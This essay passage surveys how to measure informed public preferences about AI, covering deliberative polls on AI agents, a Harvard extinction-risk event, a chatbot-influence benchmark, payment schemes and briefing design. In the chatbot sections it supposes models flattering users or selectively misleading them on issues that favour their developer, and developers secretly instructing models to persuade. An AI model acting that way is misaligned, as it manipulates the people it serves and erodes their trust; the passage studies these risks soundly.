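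In November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India deliberated on AI agents at a forum that Stanford held with six companies, including Meta, Microsoft and PayPal. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if there were safeguards, such as having to approve an action before it became final. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) gives a similar account. Neither summary includes percentages, so neither shows how many people changed their minds.

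A payment agent that needs approval for every transaction exposes its user to much less financial risk, so participants may have accepted it without becoming more willing to take such risks. A survey that offered only "allow" or "forbid" would not have shown this.

Small samples limit what these polls can detect. In October 2025 Stanford held a national poll on proposals from Colorado's AI law, which regulates algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants nationwide and 273 controls. On a question that divides people evenly, chance could easily produce a gap of up to nine points between the final answers of two groups this size. For the separate Colorado sample of 52 participants and 67 controls, the figure is about 18 points. Comparing each person's answers before and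 after deliberating is more precise, but small effects would still be hard to detect.

### One evening at Harvard

The organisers of a deliberative poll try to balance the arguments, but at a public event at Harvard in March 2026, most of the information came from one side. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk arguing that sufficiently advanced AI could drive humanity extinct. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions.

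About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among these respondents, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* found that the people who knew least changed their estimates of the risk most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the topic, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, and the average rose by 12 points. Among the 10 self-described experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. The newcomers also became much more confident in their answers.

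Before the event, people's estimates had little to do with how familiar they were with the topic. Afterwards, less familiar people tended to give higher estimates. The newcomers therefore moved away from the experts' view rather than catching up with it. Perhaps they found the argument convincing because they didn't know the replies to it, or perhaps the experts were too attached to their existing opinions.

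The survey can't settle this, and there are other reasons for caution. The audience had chosen to attend an event about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and half the audience isn't in the results. There was no control group. The survey was anonymous, but people who had just listened to Soares may still have felt some pressure to agree with him. He and Kestin also wrote the study.

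### Learning from a chatbot

A chatbot can explain a risk to millions of people at any hour and answer each person's questions. It can also persuade them, so we need some way to tell informing from persuading.

In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) propose using deliberative polls as the standard for judging a chatbot's influence on people's views. If talking to a chatbot changes people's views in the same way as balanced information and discussion do, that is some evidence that the chatbot's influence is benign. People can use this test without first agreeing on which views are correct.

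The researchers tested this with 4,088 Americans and six models widely used in 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each person gave their views on proposals from one of 12 topics, such as climate policy or chatbots, and then chatted with a model. Three-quarters discussed their topic, for ten minutes on average, and the rest talked about travel. The researchers then compared the average change in views on each of 65 proposals with the change in an earlier deliberative poll.

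About 44% of those who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. Answers on the AI proposals moved by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The average changes tended to go in the same direction as those in the deliberative polls. This link was statistically significant for the political and AI proposals, but the conversations about travel showed no such link.

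But the chatbots didn't bring people's opinions closer together. In the original polls, the gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on average, while after the chats it was practically unchanged. The spread of individual opinions grew a little, though not detectably more than in the control group. Hewitt and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, that the chatbots may have told people what they wanted to hear, which strangers with opposing views are less likely to do.

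A correlation across 65 proposals also does little to protect people on any single one. A model could match the polls on 64 proposals and mislead people about the one its developer cares about. Hewitt and colleagues say that a difference from the polls would be especially worrying if it benefited the model's developer. They also warn against training models to match the polls, and say that a chatbot might sometimes inform people better than a poll did.

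### Telling information from persuasion

Testing people's knowledge afterwards isn't enough to rule out manipulation. A chatbot could tell a user ten true things about the convenience of instant payment and nothing about fraud. She would do well on a test of those ten facts and still have a misleading picture of instant payment.

A better test is to have two chatbots explain the choice, one instructed to argue for paying at once and the other for asking first, with both limited to accurate facts. If users form much the same preferences whichever chatbot they talk to, those preferences probably reflect the facts. But if each group sides with its own chatbot, the developer could get either result by choosing the instructions.

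This is a practical version of the earlier idea that a preference counts as informed only if it stays the same across several accurate presentations. It matters more as models become better at persuasion. The shifts in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment were modest compared with those in a 2025 study by Hackenburg and others, who told the models to persuade. A developer could do the same without users knowing.

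People may not notice when a chatbot influences them. Participants rated GPT-5 significantly lower than the other models on most qualities, such as how accurate and enjoyable its replies were, but it changed their views about as much. A developer therefore can't rely on people's ratings of a conversation to tell whether its chatbot informs or manipulates them.

### Paying people to learn

Good information only helps if people read it, and someone answering a survey has little reason to spend an hour studying fraud statistics. In *Eliciting Informed Preferences*, Camara, Immorlica and Lucier (2025) design payments that give people a reason to learn before they answer.

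They start from a standard way to find out what something is worth to a person. Suppose a company wants to know how much users value an agent that checks invoices more carefully. A user names the most she would pay, say £5 a month, and a computer then draws a price at random. If the price is £5 or less, she buys the service at that price; otherwise, she doesn't buy it. She can't gain by naming a false figure, because her figure affects whether she buys but not the price. But if she has no idea how useful the checks are, her honest answer is still a guess.

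Camara and colleagues add a bet. Before naming her own figure, each user predicts the average of everyone's figures, and earns more the closer she gets. For example, the company might pay £50 minus the square of her error in pounds. If she predicts £8 and the average is £5, she receives £41.

The bet rewards her for learning about other people's answers, although the company wants her to learn what the service is worth to her. The bet still works because a large enough reward leads people to look for any information that affects everyone's answers. The remaining mistakes are unrelated to one another, so they cancel out in the average of a large group.

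In a similar scheme for voting, people first predict the margin and then vote. The organiser follows the majority and pays for accurate predictions, but not for votes. If a user suspects that her interests resemble other people's, working out what she would want helps her predict the result.

This theoretical result makes the demanding assumptions that the organiser can recruit as many people and spend as much as necessary, and that everyone can find out what the option is worth to them at some finite cost. Even then, the payments may not produce the best outcome, though Camara and colleagues prove that the outcome will be at least as good as choosing whatever looked best at the start. They also prove that for some other questions, such as how many people would buy at a given price, no scheme can give the same guarantee.

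Users of the payment agent could plausibly learn enough by reading the company's records. But no amount of study, however well funded, would tell someone what the release of a powerful AI model will turn out to be worth to her.

### Predicting what people would say if they knew more

Researchers can also estimate people's informed preferences without informing anyone, as in the election with a knowledge test that Brennan described. The political scientists Larry Bartels, Scott Althaus and Martin Gilens have each used survey data to predict how people would answer if they knew as much as better informed people of similar age, income, education and other traits.

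Suppose a company asks 1,000 users whether the agent should ask before paying, and tests whether they know the fraud rate.

| Users | Number | Want the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, know the rate | 100 | 60% |
| Younger, don't know it | 300 | 40% |
| Older, know the rate | 50 | 80% |
| Older, don't know it | 550 | 50% |

In the original answers, 49.5% of users want the agent to ask first. To simulate an informed public, the researcher applies the 60% rate among informed younger users to all 400 younger users, and the 80% rate among informed older users to all 600 older users, which gives 72% overall. Counting only the informed users would give 67%, because too few of them are older.

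In a 1996 article, Bartels applied the method to six American presidential elections. He estimated that sitting presidents did almost five percentage points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates almost two points better. As in Althaus's work, uninformed voters' mistakes didn't cancel out.

The main objection is again that something other than knowledge may explain why informed users answer differently. They may have looked up the fraud rate because they receive large invoices, or because they were already worried about fraud, in which case their caution came before the knowledge. If the other 850 users pay small bills and worry less, learning the rate might change few of their answers, and the true figure could be much closer to 49.5% than to 72%. The researcher could add invoice size to the comparison, but the users will always differ in other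 ways too.

An experiment avoids this problem. If the company told a random half of its users the fraud rate, the two halves would otherwise differ only by chance, so any large gap between their answers would come from the information. Gilens used both experiments of this kind and ordinary survey data. He also found that a test of general political knowledge missed much of the effect of specific facts. A quiz about how language models work would probably be just as poor a guide to what users would want if they knew the fraud rate.

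AI systems may soon offer another way to skip the learning. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes "AI-delegated deliberation", in which AI agents deliberate for their users, as a way round people's limited time and attention. But if a user's agent reads the briefing and changes its position while she does something else, she hasn't become informed. The agent has estimated what she would think, which is another form of correction, and she would need to check the estimate before anyone treated it as her view.

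### Who writes the briefing?

Someone has to choose the facts for any briefing, and Hewitt and colleagues admit that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". At the 2025 forum on agents, outside reviewers, including the non-profits Center for Democracy and Technology and Collective Intelligence Project, checked the materials for balance and accuracy. Some also answered participants' questions as experts.

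However, the Collective Intelligence Project says in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* that it convened the forum with Stanford and the companies. A sceptic could reasonably want a reviewer who had no part in running the event, though the organisation's role doesn't show that the briefing was biased.

The questions people are asked can matter more than the facts they are given. The forum was to cover questions that the AI industry was already considering, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*. Meta lists its guiding questions as how people should use AI agents and where users see the most value in them. Both take for granted that companies will offer agents. Even a balanced briefing on these questions would leave out people who think that agents shouldn't handle money at all.

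The order in which people receive information could also affect their answers. In March 2024, the Program for Public Consultation (2024) told survey respondents about the benefits of AI, such as earlier detection of tumours and trillions of dollars of economic growth, and then about the concerns. Researchers can check for an order effect by reversing the order for half the respondents.

The company could supply its fraud records for a briefing on the payment agent, and a consumer group could write the case for asking first. An honest briefing on the release of a powerful model would have to explain that expert groups differ eightfold on the chance of extinction, and why, so it couldn't give a single figure for the chance of catastrophe. Some participants would probably remain unsure.

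### Do the changes last?

Participants in the 2023 forum answered only one survey after the event, the Harvard audience answered again the same evening, and the people in Hewitt and colleagues' experiment answered after a short chat. None of these studies shows what people thought months later. More encouragingly, Hewitt and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand, who found that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. But the leaflet about overdetection in the Australian breast screening trial changed what women intended to do and had no visible effect on what they did.

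How much forgetting matters depends on what people's answers are used for. If a user chooses her own agent's settings after a briefing and later forgets what the briefing said, the company should remind her. If a sample of the public helps to set a rule, it matters less whether its members remember the figures a year later, just as a verdict still stands after the jurors forget the evidence.

The facts can also go out of date. Hewitt and colleagues left immigration out of their comparison because the relevant information had changed since the last poll. AI changes quickly too, and people who approved of an agent in 2025 were judging a different product from the one sold now. A limit such as one fake payment in 200 should last longer, because the company can test each new version against it.

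### Speaking for people who weren't there

After a deliberative poll, the participants no longer resemble the public, since they have learned things that most people haven't. Fishkin answers that they show what everyone else would think under the same conditions. His answer holds only if the participants were typical to begin with.

Chang and colleagues adjusted their results to match each country's population on characteristics such as age, gender and education, and they think the results generalise. But only about 9% of the people interviewed took part. Adjusting for age or education can't correct for differences in how curious people are or whether they have a free weekend. The simulated informed public has the same weakness.

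Even if the sample is typical, someone who didn't take part may ask why the participants' conclusions should override her own. The organisers can give her a good answer if they know what changed people's minds. For example, if most participants switched to "ask first" when they learned that the bank doesn't refund mistaken payments, she can check that fact herself. If she still prefers instant payment, she can change the setting on her own agent.

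A member of the public can't opt out of the release of a dangerous model. If 60% of the public opposed a release but only 40% of an informed sample did, the company couldn't honestly claim that the public was in favour. It could say that people tended to drop their objections after learning certain facts, and publish those facts with both sets of answers so that others could judge whether the facts justified the change.
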